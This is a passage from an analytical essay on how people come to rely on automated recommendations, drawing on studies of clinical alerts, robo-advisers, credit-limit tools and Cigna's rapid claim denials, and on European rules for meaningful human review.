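For a pop-up, this is the same as decision time. For an alert that waits in a list, it includes the wait as well.

In *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, Baysari, Zheng and colleagues (2020) calculated dwell times for 25,965 drug interaction warnings from three years of records. The median was 8 seconds, and the longest was 4,913 seconds (nearly 82 minutes). Clinicians dismissed the ten most frequent warnings after a median of 7 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for warnings that appeared only once. Familiarity could explain the difference, but so could the content, since a rare warning may be harder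 to understand or concern a more dangerous combination.

Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, timed 1.2 million pop-ups at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. They excluded any open for more than ten minutes, assuming the clinician had turned to something else. The median pop-up stayed open for 2.4 seconds in the hospitals and 3.6 in the clinics, and clinicians closed 67% of the hospital pop-ups in under three seconds. The count of about 53,000 ward pop-ups a month cited in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts* appears to come from this study. The 2019 study's own table gives a total of about 59 hours a month, not 71, which makes the average four seconds, well above the median because a few pop-ups stay open much longer than the rest.

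Hospital alerts about patient safety had a median dwell time of 5.2 seconds. Clinicians may have taken them more seriously, but the researchers point out that these alerts were also rarer, and that clinicians more often had to type an answer or change an order to close them. The required response alone makes a large difference, since hospital alerts that clinicians accepted took a median of 2.2 seconds and those that needed a typed answer or a choice from a menu took 7.1. A hospital could probably lengthen dwell times considerably by adding a menu, even if clinicians thought no harder about the advice.

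During the study, some of Duke's clinics introduced a new alert for uncontrolled blood pressure that required clinicians to choose a reason or a planned response. The median dwell time was 10 seconds in the first two months, fell to 6 in the third and stayed there. Dwell time therefore took about three months to plateau, but this estimate may represent very few cases, because the typical clinician saw only 12 pop-ups of all kinds a month. The drop does not by itself show growing reliance, because clinicians may have learned where to find the right option or stopped reading the alert.

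Baysari and colleagues separated the effect of how many alerts people had already seen from the effect of what the alerts said. They asked 127 students, who had never prescribed with a system that shows alerts, to order 60 medicines as quickly as possible. Alerts appeared on 10%, 50% or 80% of the orders, so each student saw about 6, 30 or 48 alerts. Everyone then placed the same 20 orders and saw the same ten alerts.

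| Alerts seen beforehand | Median dwell time | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 15.6 s | 87% |
| About 30 | 10.8 s | 91% |
| About 48 | 10.2 s | 86% |

Most of the change seems to happen within the first 30 alerts, since the difference between the last two groups could easily be due to chance. The faster students were no less accurate, and dwell time did not predict whether a response was correct. This counts against treating a short dwell time as proof of carelessness, although students with little medical knowledge may not have gained much from reading longer.

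### Fatigue or learned discounting

When clinicians stop responding to alerts, the usual explanation is alert fatigue, the idea that too many alerts, or too many irrelevant ones, lead people to ignore them all, including those that matter. Researchers rarely say how to recognise it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. The most common measures in the reviews were the number of alerts and the rates at which clinicians accepted or overrode them.

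Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, followed 178 physicians for 36 weeks as they received alerts that a patient might be eligible for a clinical trial. Physicians responded to about half of the alerts at first and to 35% by the end, according to Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*. The response rate fell by 2.7% every two weeks, and at that pace it would take almost a year to halve. Some later accounts give the 2.7% as a weekly figure, but that would have brought the rate down to about 19% by the end of the study. The two-week figure gives 31%, which is much closer to the reported 35%.

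The physicians may have been tired of alerts in general rather than these in particular, since their records probably produced many others. Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* counts 907 of these alerts, an average of five per physician, or one every seven weeks. Alternatively, the later alerts may have been less useful. If physicians referred their most suitable patients first, the remaining alerts would have concerned people who were unsuitable or had already refused. That would fit the steeper fall in referrals, from about 33% of alerts to 9%.

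*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. If clinicians simply become desensitised to an alert, acceptance should start high and then fall, but six newly introduced reminders showed no such pattern. Acceptance was, however, about 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

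A repeated reminder usually gives the clinician little new information, so ignoring it may be sensible. Ignoring reminders could also cause the repetition, because an ignored reminder is likely to come back at the patient's next visit. The number of alerts may matter less than their content. In Dexheimer, Kirkendall and colleagues' *The effects of medication alerts on prescriber response in a pediatric hospital* (2017), seeing more alerts in a day did not directly make clinicians less responsive.

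An acceptance rate doesn't show whether clinicians ignore alerts out of fatigue or through learned discounting, in which they work out which alerts are poor and ignore only those. For example, a hypothetical ward might receive 100 alerts a month, 20 of them useful.

| | Useful alerts accepted | Poor alerts accepted | Acceptance rate | Appropriate responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 18 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 58% | 58 |
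| Sixth month, after learned discounting | 18 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 22% | 94 |
| Sixth month, with fatigue | 6 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 22% | 70 |

Acceptance of alerts falls from 58% to 22% whether the cause is discounting or fatigue. Discounting makes the ward safer and more efficient, while fatigue makes clinicians miss 14 useful alerts instead of two.

Ray and colleagues recommend measuring fatigue as a significant, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. This is much better than counting overrides, but researchers should apply it to useful alerts separately. If ignoring a poor alert counts as appropriate, the total number of appropriate responses in the example rises from 58 to 70 as fatigue sets in, because poor alerts are so common. The measure also requires someone to judge which alerts were useful. Ancker and colleagues could not do this for more than a million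 alerts, so they counted repeats instead.

Discounting can also turn into fatigue. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), a clinician described reading an alert properly the first time and afterwards dismissing it because "I just know that this is not relevant to me." That judgement may have been correct at first, but someone who no longer reads the alert will not notice when it concerns a different drug or a patient at greater risk. Some of the clinicians interviewed broke the habit after they changed roles or made a mistake, so a clinician's reliance curve might fall for months and then jump.

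A hospital could test the two explanations by removing the poorest alerts and watching how clinicians respond to the useful ones that remain. Clinicians who had been dismissing only the poor alerts would already be accepting most of the useful ones, so their responses would change little. Fatigued clinicians should start accepting more of the useful alerts, though perhaps only after seeing enough good ones to break the habit of dismissing them.

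### Accepting advice that people trust less

Hospital logs rarely record what clinicians think of an alert. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, October 2026) reports an experiment that recorded both trust and acceptance. The participants were 59 nurses and nine physicians recruited through a paid online panel, and their qualifications were not independently checked. Each participant read 21 short descriptions of fictional patients, with a diagnosis and recommendation from an AI system. Ten recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one and rated their trust in it, then learned whether it was right and gained or lost points.

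Participants accepted 84% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones. After adjustment for other factors, they trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than right ones on a seven-point scale. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, even before they saw the answer. About 66% of their decisions were correct, compared with 52% for someone who rejected every recommendation. Those who accepted a wrong recommendation may have trusted it, while those who rejected it lowered the average, so the averages do not show that people knowingly accepted advice they distrusted.

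There is little sign that participants learned to reject bad advice. The first four recommendations were all correct, and 41% of participants accepted the fifth, which was wrong. Participants accepted 51% of the later wrong recommendations, although by then they had seen the system make mistakes. The later patients may have been harder to judge, so this does not prove that feedback had no effect. Each participant saw one of two sets of patients, and trust declined over the session with only one of the sets.

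The experiment measured acceptance, not speed. Participants had 45 seconds per page for one set of patients and no limit for the other, but the patients also differed, so comparing the sets would not isolate the effect of the limit. The researchers counted 50 missing decisions in the timed set as rejections. Participants had answered the questions about trust and difficulty in all 50 cases, so some may have skipped the decision instead of running out of time. Excluding these cases changes the results only slightly. Participants then accepted 52% of wrong recommendations, and the share of right ones they rejected falls from 16% to 13%.

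Choudhury and colleagues contrast their findings with those of a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists classified images with advice from an AI system. The dermatologists followed correct advice more often than incorrect advice, but they followed little of it overall. These findings also concern how much people relied on advice, not how quickly they came to rely on it.

Expertise probably explains part of the contrast. The dermatologists were specialists working in their own field. Most participants in the newer experiment were nurses judging diagnoses, and the experiment was not meant to test whether they could diagnose the patients themselves. People who are more accurate on their own have less reason to defer, so the dermatologists' reluctance and the nurses' willingness could both have been reasonable at first. But by the end of the 21 cases, the nurses had seen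 a system that was wrong more than half the time.

The tasks also differed in how people could respond to the advice. Dermatologists who disagreed could choose another label for the image, while the nurses and physicians could only accept or reject the one diagnosis on the screen. Because the nurses and physicians were not asked for their own diagnosis first, their acceptances measure agreement with the advice rather than reliance on it. Running both tasks with the same people, and asking for a first answer in each, would show how much of the difference comes from the participants.

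### Advice that clinicians adapt or postpone

Clinicians' responses to automated recommendations are often too complex to classify as acceptance or rejection. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that researchers have focused too much on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI system's own task. The position paper reports no new experiment, but it draws on their earlier research with intensive care clinicians, who often followed some parts of an AI system's treatment advice, rejected others or delayed acting on it.

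A binary measure of reliance can mislead for several reasons. A clinician may follow only part of a recommendation, depending on how urgent the case is. A system that seems useful in an experiment may be unnecessary on a ward if its advice appears only after the clinician has entered her order. The system's task may also be only a small part of the clinician's work. For example, a wrong diagnosis from the system might prompt her to run a test or arrange an early follow-up that helps the patient, but a study of diagnostic accuracy would record only that the system had misled her.

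The criticism applies more strongly to some recommendations than to others. A warning that a patient is allergic to penicillin leaves little to negotiate, so whether a clinician accepts or overrides it is a reasonable measure of reliance. A sepsis treatment plan has several parts, which a clinician can start at different times. Sivaraman and colleagues want researchers to keep measuring trust and reliance, but also to study the advice within clinicians' ordinary work and measure what it contributes there.

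Interval measures could suit this approach if researchers timed each part of a recommendation separately. For example, a sepsis alert might advise a lactate test, blood cultures, antibiotics and fluids. A physician closes it within five seconds and chooses "review later". She orders the lactate test after 6 minutes, the cultures after 10 and the antibiotics after 95, once the lactate result has arrived. She never orders the fluids because the patient has heart failure. A log that recorded only her first click would count the alert as postponed or overridden, although she ordered three of the four items within two hours.

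The sequence of the clinician's actions also shows how she used the advice. She ordered a test because of the alert, but waited for the result before giving the drug. If she waited for the result for months and then began ordering antibiotics before it arrived on most alerts, that would be good evidence of growing reliance. A researcher could date the change without deciding whether she accepted each alert. The comparison would need patients who were about equally ill, because waiting is more dangerous for some than for others.

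*Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* measures parts of this process by separating the time clinicians spend completing an alert from the time they spend postponing it. It also divides the number of times an alert appears by the number of times clinicians complete it. If an alert appears 12 times and clinicians complete it three times, the ratio is four. This ratio would reveal postponement that the dwell time of each pop-up would not show.

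*Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts* measures the response in days, by recording how long the system displays each medication alert during a hospital stay. Of 11,428 alerts, 56% disappeared, and the median display lasted three days. Alerts about allergies had a median of one day. This method can detect a delayed response, such as when a doctor ignores an alert on Monday but changes the prescription on Wednesday. But an alert may also disappear because a course of treatment has ended, and if an alert is still displayed when the patient goes home, the observation is censored, meaning that the time to a response is unknown. Researchers would need to know why each prescription changed before they counted the change as reliance.

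### When outcomes arrive late or not at all

Clinicians who postpone or adapt advice have particular trouble learning whether it was good, because they make several other decisions between the alert and the outcome. Even a simple response to an alert may bring no useful feedback. Baysari and colleagues gave their students no feedback, and whether the earlier alerts had mostly flagged real errors made no difference to how long students spent on later ones. The researchers suggest that students could not find out how accurate the alerts were, and note that hospital doctors rarely get feedback on their responses either.

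Delayed feedback alone can postpone justified reliance by many cases. The operator described earlier needed 15 successes in a row before she had reason to rely on an aid. On a ward with two alerts a day, she sees the fifteenth alert on day 8. If each outcome takes five days to reach her, she learns of the fifteenth success on day 13, after about 26 alerts. If she starts relying on the aid then, a researcher who assumed immediate feedback would wrongly judge her 11 alerts too slow.

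Missing outcomes distort a physician's estimate of a system's accuracy more when they are not missing at random. Suppose a physician dismisses 20 sepsis alerts, five of which were right. Colleagues tell her about four of those five patients because they deteriorated, but nobody mentions the 15 who were well. In the cases she hears about, the system was right every time, although it was right in only a quarter of all 20. She may start to rely on it too much, and the formula for updating her estimate would not correct the error, because it can use only the outcomes she knows about.

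Experience can lead doctors to rely too little on drug warnings. If ignoring a certain warning harms one patient in 200, a doctor who overrides it 100 times has a 61% chance of seeing no harm. She would reasonably feel that her experience supported overriding it, even if the harm was serious enough to justify the warning. Treatment can also hide whether an alert was correct. A patient who recovers after early antibiotics may have had sepsis that the drugs stopped, or may never have had it.

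Hospitals could reduce these problems by reviewing a random sample of alerts, including dismissed ones, and telling clinicians what they found. The reviews would take time, and experts would sometimes disagree about whether a patient had sepsis. But the sample would give clinicians a fairer picture of the alert than the cases they happen to hear about. Researchers could also use the date each clinician received the results to work out what she knew when her behaviour changed.

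## Investment, lending and insurance claims

Investment firms, lenders and insurers keep records of how people respond to automated recommendations. Doing nothing looks like accepting the recommendation in some of these records and like ignoring it in others, so researchers need to know what the software does when nobody responds.

| Recommendation | Clock starts when | Acceptance | Unit of time | If the person does nothing |
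|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to rebalance a portfolio | The alert arrives | The investor makes the suggested trades | Hours or days for one alert, alerts or months for time to reliance | The portfolio stays as it was, which looks like rejection |
| Offer to manage the money automatically | The service becomes available | The investor switches it on | Days or months | Once it is on, the software keeps investing, which looks like reliance |
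| Suggested credit limit | The limit appears on screen | The loan officer leaves it unchanged | Seconds for one decision, applications or months for time to reliance | If the software has already filled in the limit, it stands, which looks like reliance |
| Proposed denial of an insurance claim | The case reaches the reviewer | The reviewer signs | Seconds for one decision, claims for time to reliance | The claim waits, but one signature may cover many claims that she never opened |

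Researchers can mismeasure reliance if they treat inaction as a decision. Suppose two investors ignore their accounts for a year. One has an automated portfolio, so the log appears to show twelve months of reliance. The other receives alerts, so the log appears to show that she rejected every one. Researchers can avoid this mistake by counting only active choices, such as switching a service on or off.

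### Alerts to rebalance a portfolio

A robo-adviser is software that recommends or manages investments. *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2024) studied one that a French asset manager introduced in August 2017 for people with workplace savings plans. It proposed a mix of funds to each investor. If her portfolio later drifted too far from that mix, it emailed her to suggest that she log in. The website then offered trades that would restore the mix, and she could accept or refuse them.

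By November 2018, about 647,000 employees had access to the service and 14,635, just over 2%, had subscribed. The rest had not subscribed by then, so their time to reliance was censored. The results on alerts therefore come from a minority who were unusually willing to subscribe.

Subscribers rebalanced in about 44% of the months in which they received an alert. Some might have done so anyway, so the researchers compared them with people who had started to sign up but then declined. Because the researchers knew the rule behind the alerts, they could work out when these people would have received one. Subscribers were 29% more likely to rebalance, against a baseline of 10% in the comparison group. The 29% is presumably in percentage points, since a 29% rise on a base of 10% would give only about 13%. When people in the comparison group traded, they tended to move away from their target mix,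 so most of the subscribers' response looks like reliance on the alerts rather than coincidence.

TSE Reflect's *Do robots make us better investors?* (2025) sums up the study by saying that investors who rebalance typically follow the robot. They did so about 85% of the time. But if that figure also holds in months with an alert, only about 37% of alerts led to the recommended trades (0.44 × 0.85).

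In falling markets, subscribers rebalanced after only 22.5% of alerts, compared with 48% at other times. Those who did rebalance followed the recommendation about as often as usual. The recommended trades appeared only after a subscriber logged in, so many of those who did nothing may never have seen them. They may have stayed away to avoid seeing their losses, which wouldn't necessarily mean they trusted the software less.

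The data are monthly, so an investor who responded within an hour looks the same as one who waited three weeks. An investor who received an alert on the 30th and acted on the 2nd would appear to have ignored it. Subscribers also received an alert in only 8.6% of months, or about once a year. At that rate, the operator in the earlier example would need more than 14 years to see the 15 successes in a row that gave her reason to rely on an aid.

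Waiting cost these investors little on average. From September 2017 to June 2021 subscribers earned 12.61%, and they would have earned 12.85% if the software had carried out every recommendation immediately. But the effect varied widely. Automatic rebalancing would have added at least 4.1 percentage points a year to the returns of the 1% of investors who lost most by keeping control, and taken at least 8.7 points from the returns of the 1% who gained most. The investors who gained did so by ignoring advice that was good on average, and they may have wrongly concluded that they should keep ignoring it.

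When a bank employee passes on automated advice, a customer who accepts it may be relying on the employee rather than the software. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with a large European savings bank to compare investment advice from an AI system alone with advice that people and the system produced together. Researchers need this kind of comparison to distinguish the two forms of reliance.

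### Switching automated lending on and off

Ge, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Robot Interaction*, studied a robo-adviser that invests without needing approval for each decision. Its users were lenders on a large Chinese peer-to-peer lending website, where individuals lend money directly to strangers. A lender chose an amount and a level of risk, and the robo-adviser then selected loans and bid on them until the lender switched it off. The researchers measured reliance as the share of a lender's bids that the robo-adviser made.

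Among the roughly 1,000 lenders who had invested both before and after the service began in April 2015, more than half of all first uses came in the first month and nearly three-quarters within three months. These percentages exclude lenders who never tried the service, so they overstate how quickly the group adopted it. In the full sample of 4,374 lenders, 63% used it at least once by June 2016. If the same was true of the 1,000, only about a third of them had tried it after one month and just under half after three. The median time to first use for the whole group would then be more than three months, compared with less than one month for those who used the service.

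Lenders who had seen more of their own loans default before the launch were less likely to try the robo-adviser. Doubling the number of defaults would cut the odds of trying it by about 29%. According to the paper, a 1% rise in defaults cut the odds by 39%, but the model uses the logarithm of the number of defaults, so the 39% corresponds to about 2.7 times as many defaults.

Lenders also used the robo-adviser less after a month in which more of its loans had defaulted. Defaults from two months earlier had no clear effect, and neither did the rate of return. Ge and colleagues describe this as a swift reaction to recent events. The average effect was small. With the same correction, a doubling of defaults in one month lowered the robo-adviser's share of bids the next month by about one percentage point.

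Lenders whose use of the robo-adviser fluctuated most earned lower returns, and the researchers concluded that people would do better to leave it switched on. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because defaults reduce returns and also prompt lenders to change their settings, so poor returns may have caused some of the fluctuation. In the same models, lenders who made a larger share of their bids through the robo-adviser also earned less, other things being equal, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' advice.

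### Forty share-price forecasts

In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) asked 143 students to forecast whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds. In each round, a student could make her own forecast or use an algorithm's, and the researchers recorded which she chose. She earned 50 cents if the forecast was right. The students knew that the algorithm was right 70% of the time, whereas guessing would be right about half the time. After every round they saw what the price had done and how much they would have earned by always using the algorithm.

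Students had to choose whether to hand each decision to the algorithm before they saw its forecast, so agreeing with the forecast could not be mistaken for relying on it. They handed over 25% of decisions in the first five rounds, 42% in the next five and 46% in the five after that. The share then levelled off at about 51% for the last 20 rounds. Half of the increase had occurred by about the eighth round.

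The students had enough evidence to hand over every decision to the algorithm from the start. They could match it themselves only by calculating its forecast from a formula that the researchers had given them, which five students did consistently. Those five count as rejecting the algorithm, even though their forecasts matched its own.

Between the first five rounds and the last five, 79 students increased their use of the algorithm, 17 reduced it and 47 used it equally often. The small stakes may help explain why those 47 did not change. A student who switched from guessing to the algorithm could expect to earn an extra 10 cents a round, or €4 over the whole experiment, and some may have been willing to give that up to play the game themselves.

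### How a good recommendation can lose money

The students' feedback was immediate and complete, but noisy. Over any five rounds, the algorithm had a 36% chance of doing no better than a student who guessed.

The experiment's price rule shows how this happens. Published figures determined part of each price change, and the rest was random. Suppose the figures imply a €6 rise, and an adviser recommends buying one share.

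| Random part of the price change | Chance | Result for the investor |
|---|---|---|
| +€10, +€20 or +€30 | 30% | Gains €16, €26 or €36 |
| None | 40% | Gains €6 |
| −€10 | 15% | Loses €4 |
| −€20 | 10% | Loses €14 |
| −€30 | 5% | Loses €24 |

The average result is a gain of €6, so the recommendation is good, but the investor loses money 30% of the time.

Suppose she receives one such recommendation a quarter and believes her own forecasts are right 60% of the time. She judges the adviser by the Bayesian standard described earlier, again starting from an estimate of 50% with the weight of ten cases, and has reason to rely on the adviser once her estimate reaches 60%. If the first three recommendations make money, this takes nine months. If the first one loses money, she needs four successes after it, and the total wait is 15 months. If the first two lose money, as happens 9% of the time,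 she needs six successes and waits two years. These waits differ even though the adviser is equally good and she responds sensibly in all three cases.

A participant could learn faster by checking whether the figures pointed to a rise and ignoring whether she made money. Real investors can seldom do this, because nobody tells them the rule behind share prices.

Investors learn even more slowly from annual returns whether an adviser is helping them. If an adviser adds an average of one percentage point a year, with a standard deviation of five points from year to year, the average gain would take about 100 years to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

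A running total of profits might help by averaging out some of the noise. Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues tested this in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, using a task about ordering bread for a shop. They analysed results from 609 people recruited online, of whom 516 had help from an AI system. In each of 30 rounds, those 516 chose an order, saw the system's recommendation, and then kept their own order or switched. One group of them also saw the system's total profit next to their own.

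People who saw the totals reported more trust at the end, averaging 4.84 out of 7 compared with 4.09 for people who saw only the recommendations. But they followed 48% of recommendations, compared with 45% for the recommendations-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers recruited the group with the totals four months after the others, so something besides the display could have raised its trust.

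Noise in demand had a clearer effect on reliance. For some participants daily demand stayed between 450 and 550 loaves, and for others it ranged from 50 to 950. People with erratic demand followed the system more often overall (48% of the time, compared with 38%) but trusted it less. Their use also fell by about 0.7 percentage points a round, while use among people with steady demand rose by about 0.4 points. Yet following every recommendation would have raised profits by 27% for people with erratic demand, compared with 3% for the others. Altintas and colleagues suspect that participants judged the system by how closely each order matched that day's demand. When demand is erratic, even the most profitable order will look wrong on most days.

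Early reliance may be a poor indicator of an algorithm's quality. *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, by Tse, Hanaki and Mao, reports another share-price experiment, in which participants saw an algorithm's forecast and could then submit any forecast they liked. Without a practice stage, they relied on good and poor algorithms to a similar degree.

### Credit limits that lenders can adjust

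*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a field experiment with 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later. A company called Credit2B gave these suppliers a machine-generated credit score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. The researchers randomly gave half of the suppliers a slider for adjusting the recommendations. The slider started at the machine's figure, so a supplier that never touched it would appear to agree with the recommendation.

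After one group got the slider, the average gap between the recommended limits and what suppliers lent grew by 18% more in that group than in the other. This figure describes the change in the average gap, not the share of recommendations rejected, and it could reflect many small adjustments or a few large ones. Still, the result suggests that suppliers had agreed with the recommendations partly because they had no easy way to disagree. If a bank added a similar slider, a researcher who tracked only how closely loans matched the recommendations could mistake the change for a loss of trust.

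Suppliers with the slider chose customers who later paid better, but the improvement came only from private firms with no public accounts or social media presence. Where suppliers were competing for a customer, the slider led to riskier lending but also more sales. A supplier who raised a limit to win an order may have believed the machine's score and decided the business was worth the risk.

The experiment compares lending before and after the slider was introduced, so it doesn't measure how long suppliers took to rely on the automated recommendations. The researchers also describe the experiment's timeline as relatively short. To measure the time to reliance, they would need to know when each supplier first used the slider and whether she adjusted fewer limits as she saw which customers paid.

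How soon a loan officer should rely on a model depends on what she knows about the borrower that is missing from the model's data. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which automated decisions produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human ones. The human underwriters did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones. This can be consistent with the finding that discretion helped with obscure firms, because a loan can be complex even when the model has plenty of data about the borrower. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that loan officers added more to the profits from an AI model's recommendations when decisions used more soft information, which is knowledge that is hard to record in a database. An officer could therefore be right to accept the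 model's recommendation for a salaried car buyer from the first day but keep questioning it for a family firm she has known for years.

Faster acceptance of recommendations is not always better. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically.

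### Late defaults and missing borrowers

Loan officers learn slowly how the loans they approve turn out. Suppose an automated lender makes 100 nine-month loans every month, and one loan from each month's batch defaults in each of the following nine months. The quality of the loans never changes, but a person watching the account sees no defaults in the first month, one in the second, two in the third and nine in the tenth. The software looks best at the start, when she has the least evidence about it, and then appears to get worse for nine months. If she switches it off in the sixth month, a log would show a loss of reliance after poor results, although the software had not changed. Grouping defaults by the month in which each loan began would prevent people from mistaking this rise in defaults for a decline in the software's performance.

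A loan officer usually doesn't learn whether the applicants she rejects would have repaid. Suppose a model recommends rejecting 100 people, 40 of whom would default, far too many for the lender to make a profit. If the officer follows every recommendation, she never finds out whether the model was right. If she instead lends to the ten who seem safest to her and only one defaults, she may conclude that the model is far too strict, even though it was right about the group as a whole. Lending to ten chosen at random would be a fairer test, but about four of them would default.

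Missing outcomes also limit how well researchers can judge whether a loan officer's reliance on a model was justified. They can compare the loans she made against the model's advice with those she made on its advice, but they have no outcomes for applicants whom both she and the model rejected.

### Denying insurance claims in 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of those for which Cigna would pay for the treatment. If it was not, the system passed the claim to a doctor to sign the denial. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing 50 denials at once took about ten seconds.

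Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system used simple sorting technology, not AI, to speed up payment for common and relatively inexpensive procedures. It also said the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. Patients sued the company in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, without deciding whether the reviews had been adequate.

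The average of 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that the doctors individually reviewed few of the claims. For 300,000 claims, it amounts to 100 hours of work. If reading a patient's file takes at least a minute, the doctors could have read the files for at most 2% of the claims, and only if they spent no time on the rest. This limit holds however the time was divided among the claims, but it assumes that the log captured all of the doctors' work, including anything they read outside the system.

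The same figure is very little evidence of trust because, as on a hospital ward, doctors may respond quickly simply because their employer expects it. It also can't show whether the denials were wrong, since doctors who took longer might have applied the same payment rule and reached the same answer. Because it is a single average, it can't show whether the doctors signed this quickly from their first day or read the early files carefully and then stopped. To measure their time to reliance, a researcher would need each doctor's signing times in order, starting with her first claim. Even then, the researcher couldn't time individual decisions if the doctors signed claims in batches.

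Reviewers learn little about wrong denials unless patients appeal. If a doctor wrongly denies 100 claims and only five of the patients appeal, she can find out about at most five of her mistakes.

### How regulators judge human review

European data-protection law restricts important decisions that rest solely on automated processing, so a company may need to show that a person had a real part in the decision. These rules address the same problem as Cigna's American claims, though they did not govern them. In guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, European regulators said that human oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The United Kingdom's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely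 agree with an AI system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output.

Neither set of guidance specifies a minimum review time or override rate. The British warning comes closest to using an override rate, but under it, constant agreement is only a reason to ask for proof of review and doesn't show that no review took place.

How much a lender relies on a credit score can have legal consequences. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The court did not set a numerical threshold for "strongly". The rate at which a lender's decisions agree with the scores would be poor evidence of how strongly it draws on them, for the same reasons as in other settings.

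A fixed override rate would be a bad test of whether reviewers check a system's decisions. Suppose a system is right 99% of the time and a careful reviewer catches every mistake. She would override 1% of its decisions on average, and there is a 13% chance that she would override none of her first 200. Her record would then look the same as that of someone who signed everything unread. A reviewer with an override quota could also easily meet it by reversing good decisions at random.

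A minimum time is easier to defend, because reviewers cannot assess a file they have not had time to read. But a reviewer can leave a file open for a minute without reading it. An organisation would learn more by planting errors, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. If it spread them over a reviewer's first year, it could see whether she stopped checking, and after roughly how many claims.
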